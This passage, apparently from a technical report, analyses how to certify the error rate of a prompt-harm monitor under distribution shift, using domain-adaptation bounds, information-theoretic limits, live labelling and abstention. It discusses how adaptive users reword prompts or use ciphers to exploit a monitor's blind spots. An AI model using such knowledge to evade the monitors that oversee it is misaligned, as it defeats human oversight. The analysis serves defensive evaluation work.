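Dong and colleagues' experiments show that more similar representations don't reliably mean fewer errors. On a version of the coloured-digit task, ordinary training achieved 57.8% accuracy in the unseen domain. CORAL, MMD and DANN, three methods that only match representations across training domains, achieved 58.6%, 63.3% and 57.0%. Dong and colleagues' own method also matches the gradients, the signals that update the weights in training, and achieved 72.0%. Averaged over seven image datasets, ordinary training achieved 68.7%, the three matching methods between 66.9% and 69.2%, and their own method 71.2%. They chose each method's settings using results from the unseen domain, which an operator couldn't do without labels. The experiments also tested matching during training, whereas an operator would be checking a finished monitor.

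### A distance that samples can limit

An operator may not even be able to confirm that two distributions of T match. Dong and colleagues prove that if T has many more dimensions than there are samples, infinitely many distributions give those samples the same probability. For the same reason, samples of prompts can't provide an upper bound on total variation.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, avoid it by considering fewer events than total variation does. Their distance, which we can write as d, is the largest difference in probability over events of the form "these two classifiers disagree", where both classifiers come from a chosen family. For every classifier in the family,

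error on Q ≤ error on P + d + λ,

where λ is the smallest sum of errors on P and Q that any single classifier in the family can achieve.

If the family has a finite VC dimension, unlabelled samples are enough to put an upper limit on d, but the number needed can be very large. For thresholds on a single score, with 10,000 prompts from each source, the theorem adds 19 points for sampling error at 95% confidence. For linear heads with 896 inputs, keeping this addition below 10 points takes about 53 million prompts from each source.

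In practice, an analyst estimates this kind of distance by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, states the bound for representations and uses the distance 2(1 − 2·err), where err is the lowest error rate of any such classifier. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable, so Ben-David and colleagues used an approximation and warn that the result is no longer a valid upper bound.

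Computing λ requires labels from Q. In the cipher example, the best head classifies A as harmless and B as harmful, and its errors of 0.5% and 20% make λ 20.5%. Since d is zero, the bound on the deployment error is 21%, close to the true 20%. But an operator who assumed that λ was 1% would wrongly bound the error at 1.5%. In Zhao and colleagues' example, λ is zero for the original inputs and 100% after the encoder aligns them, so the encoder eliminates the low λ that a useful bound requires.

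The earlier paper assumes that λ is small. It acknowledges that one can construct counterexamples, but expects them not to occur in realistic problems if the family of classifiers is rich enough. It also assumes that the labelling rule for the original inputs is the same in both domains. The probability of a label given T can still differ between domains, because the paper defines it as an average over all inputs that share that T, weighted by how common each input is.

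Zhao and colleagues replace λ with the average difference between the label probabilities given T before and after deployment. In the cipher example this difference is 19.5 points, and the bound is exactly 20%. But Chen and Xia's objection to such terms applies to representations too, because the test data don't determine label probabilities for values of T that never occurred in testing.

The distance alone can be a poor guide to error, as an experiment in the earlier Ben-David paper shows. A program trained to label parts of speech in financial news was applied to biomedical abstracts, using three representations of the words. On a scale from 0 to 2, a random projection had an estimated distance of 0.22 and an error rate of 56% on the abstracts. A representation designed to align the two domains had nearly the same distance, 0.21, but an error rate of 22%. The original features had a distance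 of 1.80 and an error rate of only 25%. An operator who compared only the distances would have ranked the original features far below the random projection. The theory does account for the random projection's failure, because its training loss was also high.

### When a match would be enough

If both the distribution of T and the probability of each label given T stay the same, then T and Y together have the same distribution before and after deployment. The monitor's deployment error then equals its error on P, and a binomial limit from a held-out test set remains valid. If the match is only approximate, the change in error satisfies

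|L(w,Q) − L(w,P)| ≤ TV(P_T,Q_T) + C,

where C is the average change in the probability of harm given T, over deployment prompts whose T also occurs in testing.

If the harm policy stays the same, C is zero when the mix of prompts behind each value of T doesn't change. It is also zero when all prompts with the same T are equally likely to be harmful, as in the typing-error example.

A representation that gives every prompt its own T satisfies the second condition automatically. But then I(T;G) equals I(X;G), so comparing representations has no advantage over comparing prompts. The comparison therefore helps only if the encoder merges prompts whose differences don't affect the label. A developer can check this in advance for differences they expect, such as typing errors or paraphrases, by labelling examples of each. For a cipher that nobody anticipated, the operator needs labels from deployment.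 If the operator labelled 20 random deployment prompts whose representation is A, they would find at least two harmful ones more than 99.9% of the time.

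## What if the inputs are chosen in response to the monitor?

All the bounds so far assume that the prompts in deployment don't depend on which monitor the operator chose. But users often see the monitor's decisions. If someone rewords a blocked prompt until it gets through, the final wording depends on the monitor's parameters W.

Suppose prompts come in 20 equally common kinds, and every training run produces a monitor that mislabels all prompts of one kind and no others. The random seed determines which kind. The monitor's held-out error is always 5%, and so is its deployment error if people write prompts without regard to the monitor. But a user who knows which kind it mislabels can send only those prompts, raising the error to 100%.

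Averaged over many training runs, this user sends each of the 20 kinds equally often, so the distribution Q of deployment prompts is identical to P, and both the KL divergence and the total variation between them are zero. The earlier bounds then rule out any increase above 5%, but only for prompts drawn from Q independently of W. This user's prompts depend on W, so the 100% error doesn't contradict those theorems.

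### Adding the dependence to the bound

The argument of Lemma 1 also works with a deployment prompt X′ in place of the training sample. Let r(x,w) be the probability that monitor w mislabels prompt x. The real pair is (X′,W). The imaginary pair (X̄,W̄) consists of a test prompt X̄ from P and a monitor W̄ independent of it. Averaging r over the real pair gives the expected deployment error, and averaging it over the imaginary pair gives the expected held-out error.

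Write q(x,w) for the joint distribution of the real pair, q(x) for that of X′ alone, and p(x) and p(w) for those of a test prompt and a monitor. Then

ln [q(x,w) / (p(x) p(w))] = ln [q(x,w) / (q(x) p(w))] + ln [q(x) / p(x)].

Averaged over the real pair, the right-hand side is I(X′;W) + D(Q‖P), where the divergence compares only the prompts. Write Δ for deployment error minus held-out error, both averaged over monitors. Since r lies between 0 and 1, the remaining steps of Lemma 1 apply with σ = 1/2 and give

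|Δ| ≤ √([I(X′;W) + D(Q‖P)] / 2).

This combined bound follows from two published results but is not itself a published theorem. Xu and Raginsky state Lemma 1 for any two variables. Banerjee and Montúfar split a divergence in the same way for training samples and parameters, and they call this split the golden formula.

The derivation uses the same function r for both pairs, so it assumes that labels follow the same rule in testing and deployment, and that they can depend on the monitor only through the prompt. The first assumption fails if the harm policy changes. The second fails if annotators see the monitor's verdict and tend to agree with it. As before, the test set must also be untouched.

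The input–monitor dependence I(X′;W) belongs in a valid bound on deployment error, unlike the representation information I(X;T). But the bound also includes the shift term D(Q‖P), so a small I(X′;W) doesn't help if D(Q‖P) is large. For example, if users ignore the monitor but write in a language that never occurred in testing, I(X′;W) is zero and D(Q‖P) is infinite.

The divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the one in the shifted bound of Wu and colleagues, because the real pair now contains a deployment prompt instead of the training sample. To avoid infinite values, we can apply Lemma 1 to X′ and W and then move from Q to P with total variation:

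|Δ| ≤ √(I(X′;W)/2) + TV(P,Q).

If a tenth of the prompts are new and I(X′;W) is 0.02 nats, this version allows an increase of 20 points, while the first version is vacuous.

### How much can a user learn from yes/no replies?

*Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) surveys research on the reverse problem, in which an analyst chooses each question about a fixed dataset after seeing the earlier answers. Here, a user chooses each prompt to a fixed monitor after seeing its earlier verdicts. Some of the results carry over because mutual information is symmetric.

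A lemma by Russo and Zou shows that the information from successive answers adds up, however the analyst chooses the questions. A yes/no reply carries at most ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, so if a user learns about the monitor only from k such replies, I(X′;W) is at most k ln 2 nats.

Suppose there is no other shift, so D(Q‖P) is zero. After one reply, the combined bound allows the error on a single chosen prompt to exceed the held-out error by √(0.693/2), or 59 percentage points. After two replies it allows 83 points, and after three it is vacuous.

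An increase close to the 59 points is possible. Suppose prompts come in two equally common kinds, and each monitor mislabels one of them. The held-out error is 50%. A user can learn from one reply which kind the monitor mislabels and choose that kind for the next prompt, where the error is 100%, an increase of 50 points.

More detailed replies reveal more information. Smith describes an analyst who recovers a whole data set from the last digits of a single numerical answer. A monitor score with 1,000 possible values can carry 6.9 nats of information, about as much as ten yes/no replies.

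### Averaging over many prompts

The bound is much tighter for the average error on a long list of prompts. Let X′ now be a list of m deployment prompts, with distribution Qₘ, and let Pᵐ be the distribution of m independent test prompts. For each fixed monitor, the average error on m test prompts varies around its expected value with subgaussian parameter 1/(2√m). The same argument then gives

|Δ| ≤ √([I(X′;W) + D(Qₘ‖Pᵐ)] / (2m)).

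The table shows the increase in error that the bound allows when the divergence is zero, in percentage points.

| Yes/no replies | One chosen prompt | Average over 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 0.6 |
| 3 | vacuous | 1.0 |
| 100 | vacuous | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | vacuous | 59 |

The bound depends on the number of replies per prompt. If a service shows whether it blocked each prompt, a user who sends 10,000 prompts gets 10,000 replies, and the bound is back at 59 points. The 5.9-point figure applies if the user sees only 100 of those replies.

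The bound also requires the prompts to be independent of one another when averaged over monitors. Suppose the user in the 20-kinds example learns the blind spot and then sends 10,000 prompts of that kind. Identifying one kind out of 20 takes only 3.0 nats. For that much information, the bound would allow an increase of 1.2 points, but the true increase is 95 points.

Each prompt on its own still follows P, but all 10,000 are of the same kind, which would almost never happen with independent draws. This dependence adds 9,999 × 3.0, or about 30,000 nats, to D(Qₘ‖Pᵐ), which makes the bound vacuous. Limiting the number of replies is therefore not enough to certify the average error, and the operator also has to assume that users don't keep exploiting the same weakness.

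Russo and Zou recommend adding noise to the answers so that each one reveals less. If a service reversed one verdict in five at random, each reply would carry at most 0.193 nats, and 100 replies would allow 3.1 points instead of 5.9. But the reversals would also raise a monitor's error rate from 5% to 23%. Noise works better in data analysis, where a slightly inaccurate average is still useful.

### Counting replies directly

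For rare mistakes, counting the monitor's replies gives a tighter bound than measuring the information they carry. Smith shows that an output of k bits can raise the probability of an unlikely event by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. Suppose that, for any given prompt, at most a share γ of the monitors that training could have produced would mislabel it. If a user chooses a prompt after seeing k yes/no replies, the monitor mislabels it with probability at most 2ᵏγ.

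In the 20-kinds example, γ is 5%, so the monitor's error rate after one reply is at most 10%. A user can reach this limit. One verdict either reveals the blind spot or rules out one kind, and the monitor is then wrong on the best next prompt 1/20 + (19/20)(1/19) = 10% of the time. The combined bound gives a limit of 64%.

The improvement comes from knowing that there was only one reply. If we know only that the mutual information is at most one bit, Smith's limit is 2/log₂(1/γ), or 46%. When γ is one in 10,000, the limit based on mutual information is 15%, and the limit based on the number of replies is 0.02%.

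The counting rule needs no shift term because its assumption covers every prompt a user might choose, but that assumption is strong. Monitors trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, and a prompt that nearly all of them misclassify has a γ close to 1. A user who already knows such a prompt doesn't need any replies and would send it whatever W is, so I(X′;W) is zero and the shift term must account for all of the harm.

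### What the average means for one monitor

If we consider only the one monitor an operator has deployed, W is a constant, so its mutual information with any other variable is zero. Users may therefore have adapted to that monitor even though I(X′;W) = 0.

Write Q_w for the distribution of prompts that users send to monitor w. The golden formula then becomes

average of D(Q_w‖P) over monitors = I(X′;W) + D(Q‖P).

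For a single monitor, D(Q_w‖P) accounts for the entire effect of adaptation. When the user in the 20-kinds example knows the blind spot, this divergence is 3.0 nats for every monitor. Averaged over monitors, the prompts follow P, so D(Q‖P) is zero and all 3.0 nats are mutual information.

The combined bound therefore describes repeated runs in which the operator trains a new monitor each time and users adapt to it from scratch. The number of replies limits I(X′;W) because the user starts without knowing W. This argument fails if the monitor's weights are public, since a user may then know W before receiving any replies.

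This bound, like Theorem 1, covers only averages, so even if the weights are secret, users may do much better against the deployed monitor than against the average one.

### Models that change their own inputs

Performative prediction is the study of models that influence the data they are meant to predict, which makes Q_w depend on w. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate when it expects a borrower to default, which makes default more likely. The paper calls the rule that assigns a distribution Q_w to each model w the distribution map. Special cases of performative prediction include people changing their features to get a better decision and users rewording prompts to pass a monitor.

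Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, split a model's error after deployment into its error under current conditions and the change that deployment causes. With the test distribution as the current conditions, this is

L(w,Q_w) = L(w,P) + [L(w,Q_w) − L(w,P)].

A held-out test estimates the first term, and the combined bound limits the average of the second. A model can affect features, labels or both. The bank's prediction affects the label because a prediction of default leads to a higher interest rate, which makes the same applicant more likely to default. The combined bound would not apply to the bank because the bound assumes that the model affects labels only through the inputs. Labeling prompts by a written harm policy avoids this problem if the label depends only on the prompt's text.

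Operators often respond to a shift by retraining on recent data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how this can become a cycle, with each new model causing another shift. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the cycle converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the parameters and the data distribution is not too sensitive to them. A stable model is the best available one for the data it produces, so retraining no longer changes it. It can still have a high error, and another model might have a lower error on the data that model would produce.

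These conditions are a poor fit for a monitor under attack. A deep network's loss is generally not convex in its weights, and a tiny update that corrects one mistake may lead every attacker to switch to a completely different prompt. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same distribution, but users may keep learning about a monitor that hasn't changed and change their inputs as they do.

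In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) let the distribution depend on its own history as well as on the current model. They prove generalization bounds that use the Wasserstein distance instead of mutual information and that grow with the share of people in the sample whose data change in response to the model. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicts, while the rest of the population does the opposite. A monitor faces a similar danger if it is tested on cooperative users and then released to hostile ones.

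Rodemann and colleagues illustrate one bound with records of 60,147 people in Germany who lost their jobs in 2012. Within two weeks, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them (3.0%). For a model retrained on the changed data, the bound limits the generalization gap to about 0.3 nats of logistic loss with 95% confidence. Sampling error accounts for 0.01 of this, and the response to the predictions accounts for the other 0.29. For comparison, a model that gives every person a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693 nats.

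They also find that the model trained before anyone reacted has the tightest bound on how much its error exceeds that of the best available model. Retraining on the changed data loosens this bound, although that data still helps estimate how many people will react. Like the convergence result, these bounds assume a strongly convex loss and a smooth response, so they don't transfer directly to the 0–1 error of a neural monitor.

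The response rate, meaning the share of prompts that users change because of the monitor, can still be used to bound the monitor's error. Suppose the prompts users would have written without the monitor follow P, and at most 3% of deployment prompts differ from them. Then the total variation between P and Q_w is at most 0.03, and the monitor's error is at most 3 percentage points higher than under P, however cleverly users adapt and however many replies they have seen. This bound applies to the particular monitor deployed, while the combined bound averages over monitors. But the operator has to know the response rate, and usually can't observe what users would otherwise have written.

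As with other shifts, the miss rate can rise much more than the overall error if the people who adapt are mostly those who send harmful prompts.

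## What evidence would certify the error on shifted inputs?

Suppose a tenth of the deployment prompts are of a kind that never occurred in testing, and a monitor makes no mistakes on the rest. Its error is 0% if its verdicts on the new prompts are all right and 10% if they are all wrong. An operator who has only test labels and unlabelled traffic sees the same data in both cases. If the verdicts are wrong, a method with 95% confidence must report a limit of at least 10% in at least 95% of repetitions. Because the data are the same, it must do so when the verdicts are right too, so the method can't prove a limit below 10% however much unlabelled traffic it uses. If the harm policy may also have changed, every correct label could be the opposite of the monitor's verdict, and the only valid limit is 100%.

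A useful certificate therefore needs either labels from deployment or an assumption that connects the labels there to the tested ones.

### The same traffic with different labels

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved a limit of this kind for learning methods in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. In one of their constructions, the inputs are evenly spaced points on a line. Training uses only the odd-numbered points, which all have label 0. Deployment uses only the even-numbered points, which either all have label 0 or all have label 1. Both cases are pure covariate shift, because no point has two different labels. Any classifier's deployment errors in the two cases add up to 100%, so for every learning method, at least one of the cases gives an error of 50% or more at least half the time.

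The two sets of inputs can also look almost the same. With 1,000 points of each kind, no interval on the line differs in probability by more than 0.1 percentage points between training and deployment, so the distance d from the earlier bound for domain adaptation can be tiny while the error is large. In a second construction, some classifier does well on both P and Q, so the bound's other term, λ, is tiny, but learning fails again. Both terms are therefore necessary even under covariate shift. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on deep learning theory, draws the same conclusion about methods that train a network to make the two sets of inputs look alike, since similarity can't supply labels that the training data lacked.

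Even if every deployment prompt could have occurred in testing, that isn't enough to certify the error when there are too many possible prompts for any to appear twice. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions. In some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled.

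An operator only has to estimate the error of an existing monitor, not learn a new one. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) show in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this doesn't help in general. Even someone who knows P and the distribution of deployment prompts exactly can determine the error of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions allow just one set of label probabilities in deployment.

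For example, suppose 10% of test prompts are harmful, and a monitor flags 80% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. It flags 17% of all test prompts, and its error is 11%. In deployment, the flagged share rises to 45%. There are at least two explanations:

- Harmful prompts have become more common, and the monitor still flags the same share of each class. Then half of all prompts are harmful, the error is 15% and the miss rate is 20%.
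- Prompts of the flagged type have become more common, and a flagged prompt is as likely to be harmful as before. Then 23% of all prompts are harmful, the error is 25% and the miss rate is 6%.

If the operator sees only the flags, both explanations fit the traffic equally well. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with normal distributions, where the two explanations give different errors even though the inputs are visible.

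Garg and colleagues also propose a practical estimate called Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of test examples below it equals the measured error, then predicts that the deployment error will equal the share of live examples below the same threshold. On image and language benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But they point out that it must fail for some shifts. One clear danger is that it will count confident mistakes as correct. With a threshold below 0.8, for example, it would have done so for most of the mistakes that the classifier of Sahoo and colleagues made on noisy embeddings.

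### Labelling a random sample of live traffic

The most direct evidence is labeled inputs from deployment. Suppose an operator draws 300 prompts at random from last month's log, has people label them under the current harm policy, and finds that the monitor made no mistakes. By the same binomial calculation as for a test set, the monitor's error rate on that log is at most 1% with 95% confidence. If the monitor had made three mistakes, the limit would be 2.6%.

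This certificate doesn't depend on how the traffic differs from the test data, so it covers new languages, a changed policy, or both. It also covers users who adapted to the monitor and sent thousands of related prompts, because the randomness comes from the operator's selection, not the users. The labels have to be correct, and annotators shouldn't see the monitor's verdicts.

Like the earlier certificates, it guarantees little about the miss rate when harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none.

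Sampling prompts by the monitor's score makes some labels more informative. Suppose a log of one million prompts contains 1,000 harmful ones, distributed as follows.

| Monitor's score | Prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 900 |
| Just below the threshold | 40,000 | 90 |
| Low | 950,000 | 10 |

To find 90 of the harmful prompts that the monitor caught, an operator would have to label 100,000 random prompts but only 1,000 flagged ones. Just below the threshold, 1,000 labels provide as much information as 25,000 labels spread over the whole log. The operator then weights each label to correct for the uneven sampling, and these weights are exact because the operator chose the sampling rates.

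The scores barely reduce the labeling needed for low-scoring prompts, which make up 95% of the log. Suppose the operator labels 30,000 of them and finds nothing harmful. With 95% confidence, up to 95 harmful prompts could remain. Even if the operator knew the other two counts exactly, the upper bound on the miss rate would be (90 + 95)/(900 + 90 + 95), or 17%, although the true rate is 10%. An attack that the monitor scores as almost certainly harmless, like the requests in cipher from the earlier example, takes as many labels to find as it would without the scores.

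### When the traffic keeps changing

A 1% limit on last month's error does not apply to next month. If the two months' distributions differ by at most 0.10 in total variation, the limit for next month is 11%. The operator can't confirm the 0.10 figure from unlabelled prompts.

One can keep labelling a few random prompts and test continuously whether the error has become too high. Repeating an ordinary 5% test every day would eventually produce a false alarm. Leong describes a betting test that avoids this. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, after each observation, multiplies it by 1 + bet × (observation − expected value). Leong applied the test to classifier scores, but it also works for labelled mistakes.

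Suppose the highest acceptable error is 5% and the bet is 2. Each mistake multiplies the wealth by 2.9 and each correct verdict multiplies it by 0.9. If the error is exactly 5%, the average factor is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the wealth isn't expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, however often the operator checks. The same holds if the error varies but never exceeds 5%.

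If the error is 15% from the start, the alarm comes after about 50 labelled prompts on average. A long run of mostly correct verdicts delays the alarm by reducing the wealth. After 500 labelled prompts with an error of 2%, a jump to 15% would take more than 600 further labels to detect. Restarting the test every month prevents this, but each restart adds another 5% chance of a false alarm. Raising the alarm level to 240 keeps the chance of a false alarm over a year below 5% and adds about 35 labels to the delay.

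Leong cites Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) for sequential tests that track a deployed model's error. These tests also require labels. An alarm is strong evidence that the error exceeded the acceptable level, but the absence of an alarm does not certify that the error stayed below it.

### Reusing old labels with importance weights

If the operator can't get new labels, the old ones may still be useful under covariate shift. Let r(x) = Q(x)/P(x) be how common prompt x is in deployment relative to testing. For a fixed monitor, let ℓ(x) be the probability that it mislabels x, which is the same before and after the shift. Then

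Σ P(x) r(x) ℓ(x) = Σ P(x) [Q(x)/P(x)] ℓ(x) = Σ Q(x) ℓ(x).

The left-hand side is the average weighted loss on test prompts, and the right-hand side is the deployment error. The identity requires overlap, meaning that every deployment prompt could also have occurred in testing. Otherwise some prompts in the last sum are missing from the first.

Suppose a monitor's error is 4% on English prompts and 14% on others, and the share of English prompts falls from 90% in the test set to 50% in deployment. English test prompts get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56, and the others get 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted error is 0.9 × 0.56 × 4% + 0.1 × 5 × 14% = 9%, which is the true deployment error. The unweighted error is 5%.

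Large weights make the estimate less precise because a few test prompts then determine most of the result. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which is approximately the number of test prompts divided by their mean squared weight. In the language example, the mean squared weight is 2.8, so 10,000 test prompts have an effective sample size of about 3,600. If the mean squared weight were 50, the effective sample size would be about 200.

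The mean squared weight is at least exp(D(Q‖P)), so a divergence of 3.9 nats raises it to at least about 50. A shift in a single feature can also push it past 50. If the mean of a normally distributed feature moves by two standard deviations, the mean squared weight is e⁴ ≈ 55, and 10,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 183.

The effective sample size computed from a test set can also be badly wrong. Suppose a kind of prompt makes up one in 100,000 prompts in testing and a tenth of them in deployment. Each such prompt has a weight of 10,000, and the true effective size of a 10,000-prompt test set is about 10. But the set has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. In that case, every prompt in the set has a weight of about 0.9, and the computed effective size is the full 10,000. The only sign of the error is that the weights average 0.9 instead of 1, and rescaling them to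 average 1 would hide it.

### A certificate with learned weights

In practice, the operator also has to estimate the weights. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, train a neural network to do this. They push the weights towards an average of 1, and can also make the weighted averages of chosen features match those in deployment. They then apply a PAC-Bayes bound to the weighted error. With r̂ for the learned weights, the deployment error is

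(weighted error on the sample) + (sampling gap) + E[(r(X) − r̂(X)) ℓ(X)],

where the expectation is over test prompts. The PAC-Bayes bound limits the sampling gap. The last term is the bias from wrong weights, which more labels from P do not remove. It is at most the average distance between r and r̂, but the true r is unknown. So the computed certificate covers the deployment error only if this bias is small enough to ignore.

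Enabe and Provasi tested the method on a Portuguese bank's marketing records, training on early months and testing on later ones, and on US census data, training on one state and predicting incomes in another. They ran each of the six shifts with ten random seeds. At a nominal confidence of 95%, the bound covered the measured deployment error in every run for the three shifts where the share of positive labels stayed about the same. For the other three, where that share changed by 6, 14 and 42 percentage points, the bound covered the error in 40%, 30% and 0% of runs, respectively.

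Enabe and Provasi conclude that the covariate-shift assumption failed and that the certificate itself is sound. That is plausible, but the evidence doesn't settle it, because the share of positive labels can also change under pure covariate shift, as it did in the cipher example. The weights may also have been wrong, especially since they were capped at 5. An operator would have had no warning in either case, because the failures became visible only with deployment labels.

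Learned weights can also make the effective sample size look too large. In a simulation with the two-standard-deviation shift above, the true effective size was 1.8% of the sample, but the network's weights gave 4.3%, and capping them raised the figure to 6.0%. For safety classifiers, Leong's estimated weights were even less useful because they collapsed to the minimum for three of the four models.

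The word "anytime" in the paper's title refers to a version of the bound that holds at every sample size at once, so a developer can check it repeatedly and stop when it is low enough. Enabe and Provasi describe the penalty for this as growing very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the sample size, but their formula adds two terms that each grow with the logarithm itself. For 10,000 examples and a model fixed in advance, these terms raise the margin from 2.7 to about 3.7 points, and both figures become five times as large when the weights can reach 5. The anytime version covered the deployment error more often than the fixed version for some shifts, mainly because its limits were wider. On the bank data, it covered the error in only 2.5% of the combinations of seed and sample size.

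Weights are even riskier when developers use them for training. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues construct two tasks with the same training data and the same unlabelled deployment data. Training on reweighted examples lowers the deployment error from 100% to nearly zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other.

### The worst case within a distance

Instead of estimating how common each prompt has become, an operator can assume a maximum distance between P and Q and compute the worst error that any such Q could cause. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, do this with the Hellinger distance H, which lies between 0 and 1. Its square is one minus the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all labelled prompts. For a monitor with error e on P, and with s = 1 − (1 − H²)², their limit for the 0–1 loss is

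e + 2(1 − H²)√(s e(1 − e)) + s(1 − 2e),

provided that H² is at most 1 − √e. The formula uses nothing about the monitor except its error, so it applies equally to a linear probe and a large language model. The table compares it with the limit from total variation for a monitor whose error on P is 5%.

| Change after testing | Hellinger distance | Limit using Hellinger | Limit using total variation |
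|---|---|---|---|
| English falls from 90% to 87% | 0.03 | 7.3% | 8.0% |
| English falls from 90% to 50% | 0.32 | 40.4% | 45.0% |
| A tenth of prompts are new | 0.23 | 27.1% | 15.0% |

The Hellinger limit is better for the two changes in language and much worse for the new prompts. Some distribution at a Hellinger distance of 0.23 does give an error of 27.1%, so the worse result for the new prompts isn't due to a weakness in the proof. That distribution makes the monitor's existing mistakes more common, whereas in the example the familiar prompts keep their old proportions.

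When the error on P is estimated from a test set, the upper binomial confidence limit on that error can replace e. With the earlier limit of 6.3% and a Hellinger distance of 0.1, the deployment error is at most 14.8% with 95% confidence.

Weber and colleagues computed such certificates for large image and language models, including the first useful ones for classifiers on ImageNet. In one experiment, the classifier learned to recognize groups of digits by their colour, and the deployment data included digits with the colours swapped. The certificate followed the actual error closely, but this experiment suits the formula unusually well. If a classifier makes no mistakes on P and a share u of deployment inputs is entirely new, the limit is exactly u. This classifier mislabelled nearly all of the swapped digits, so its error was also close to u. When Weber and colleagues generated 100,000 random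 changes in how common each class was, the certificates held but were clearly higher than the actual errors.

The certificate is only as reliable as the assumed Hellinger distance. Weber and colleagues call estimating this distance from data largely an open problem, and the earlier argument that samples can't put an upper bound on total variation applies to it too.

An operator may find it easier to justify a restriction on what can change. If only the share of harmful prompts changes, HaloGuard's error stays between its false-alarm rate of 4.3% and its miss rate of 9.5%. Or suppose deployment can change only the mix of 20 kinds of prompt, and the monitor makes no mistakes on 300 test prompts of each kind. With 95% confidence, its error is then at most 2.0% on every kind, and therefore on every mix. This takes 6,000 labels, which the developer can collect before deployment. The bound still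 holds if users send only the kind of prompt the monitor handles worst, but not if they invent a new kind or seek out prompts within a kind that the monitor gets wrong.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar prompts

A monitor can also pass some prompts to a person instead of classifying them, and this can give a guarantee. Suppose a prompt is harmful exactly when some score exceeds an unknown threshold. In the training data, every harmless prompt scores at most 0.58 and every harmful one at least 0.61, so the threshold must lie between these values. A monitor that classifies only prompts scoring outside this gap never makes a mistake, whatever the deployment distribution.

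The monitor also rarely abstains if nothing has shifted. A new prompt from P falls in the gap only if, when added to the training data, it would be the highest-scoring harmless prompt or the lowest-scoring harmful one. With 10,000 training prompts, the chance of this is at most 2/10,001, or about 0.02%. After a shift, though, all the traffic could fall in the gap, and the monitor would abstain on every prompt.

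*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) extended this idea to any family of classifiers with a finite VC dimension. The method trains a classifier, then searches the family for others that agree with it on the training data but disagree with it on many of the unlabelled deployment prompts. It abstains on prompts where any of these disagree with the trained classifier. If some classifier in the family labels everything correctly, the method guarantees both a low share of wrong answers in deployment and a low rate of abstention on P. The guarantee holds even if an attacker who knows the classifier chose the deployment prompts.

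With n training prompts and n deployment prompts, both rates shrink roughly as √(d/n). For a linear head with 896 inputs, √(d/n) is 0.30 for 10,000 prompts and 0.03 for a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The method doesn't limit how often the monitor abstains in deployment, so the operator has to pay for however many human reviews the abstentions require.

The method in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) tests the unlabelled deployment prompts and accepts or rejects the whole sample. If it accepts, the classifier has a low deployment error with high probability. The test must also accept with high probability when the prompts have the same distribution as in training, so a method that always rejects doesn't qualify.

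In the threshold example, the test could count how many deployment prompts fall in the gap. If none of 30,000 independent prompts do, at most 0.01% of the traffic falls there, with 95% confidence. The error can't exceed this share, even if the monitor guesses inside the gap. The test ignores shifts that don't affect the verdict, so it can accept when total variation is close to 1. Klivans and colleagues give efficient methods for richer families, such as linear classifiers and decision trees, but only when the training inputs follow simple distributions such as the normal. There is no reason to expect a language model's activations to follow such a distribution.

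Both approaches assume that a single rule in the family gives the correct label in both training and deployment. Harmful requests written in cipher that score 0.2 would violate this assumption. Every threshold that fits the training data labels them harmless, so the monitor would not abstain, the test would accept, and the monitor would miss all of them.

### Comparing the routes

Every route in the table also needs a monitor that stays fixed. Those without deployment labels need labelled data from testing or training.

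| Route | Deployment labels | Main assumption | What it certifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random live sample | 300 without a mistake for a 1% limit | Random selection and correct labels | Error over the sampled period |
| Sequential testing | A continuing supply | Random selection and correct labels | The false-alarm rate, not the error |
| Importance weighting | None | Covariate shift, overlap and accurate weights | Error on Q |
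| Worst case within a distance | None | A cap on the distance | Error on every distribution within the cap |
| Worst tested kind | None | Deployment only changes the mix of tested kinds | Error on every such mix |
| Abstention | None | One rule in a known family is always correct | The share of wrong answers, not the share of prompts answered |
| Testable learning | None | One rule in a known family is always correct | Error on Q if the test accepts |

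An operator can combine these routes and collect new labels only where the assumptions are weakest. Suppose a tenth of the traffic is in a new language that the operator can recognize, and the rest still follows P. For the monitor with 50 mistakes on 1,000 test prompts, total variation alone gave a limit of 16.3%. If the operator labels 300 random prompts in the new language and finds no mistakes, the error there is at most 1.2% with 97.5% confidence. The error on familiar prompts is at most 6.5%, also with 97.5% confidence. The combined limit is 0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 1.2% = 6.0%, with 95% confidence. This limit still assumes that the familiar prompts and their labels have not changed, which the operator could check by labelling some recent familiar prompts too.
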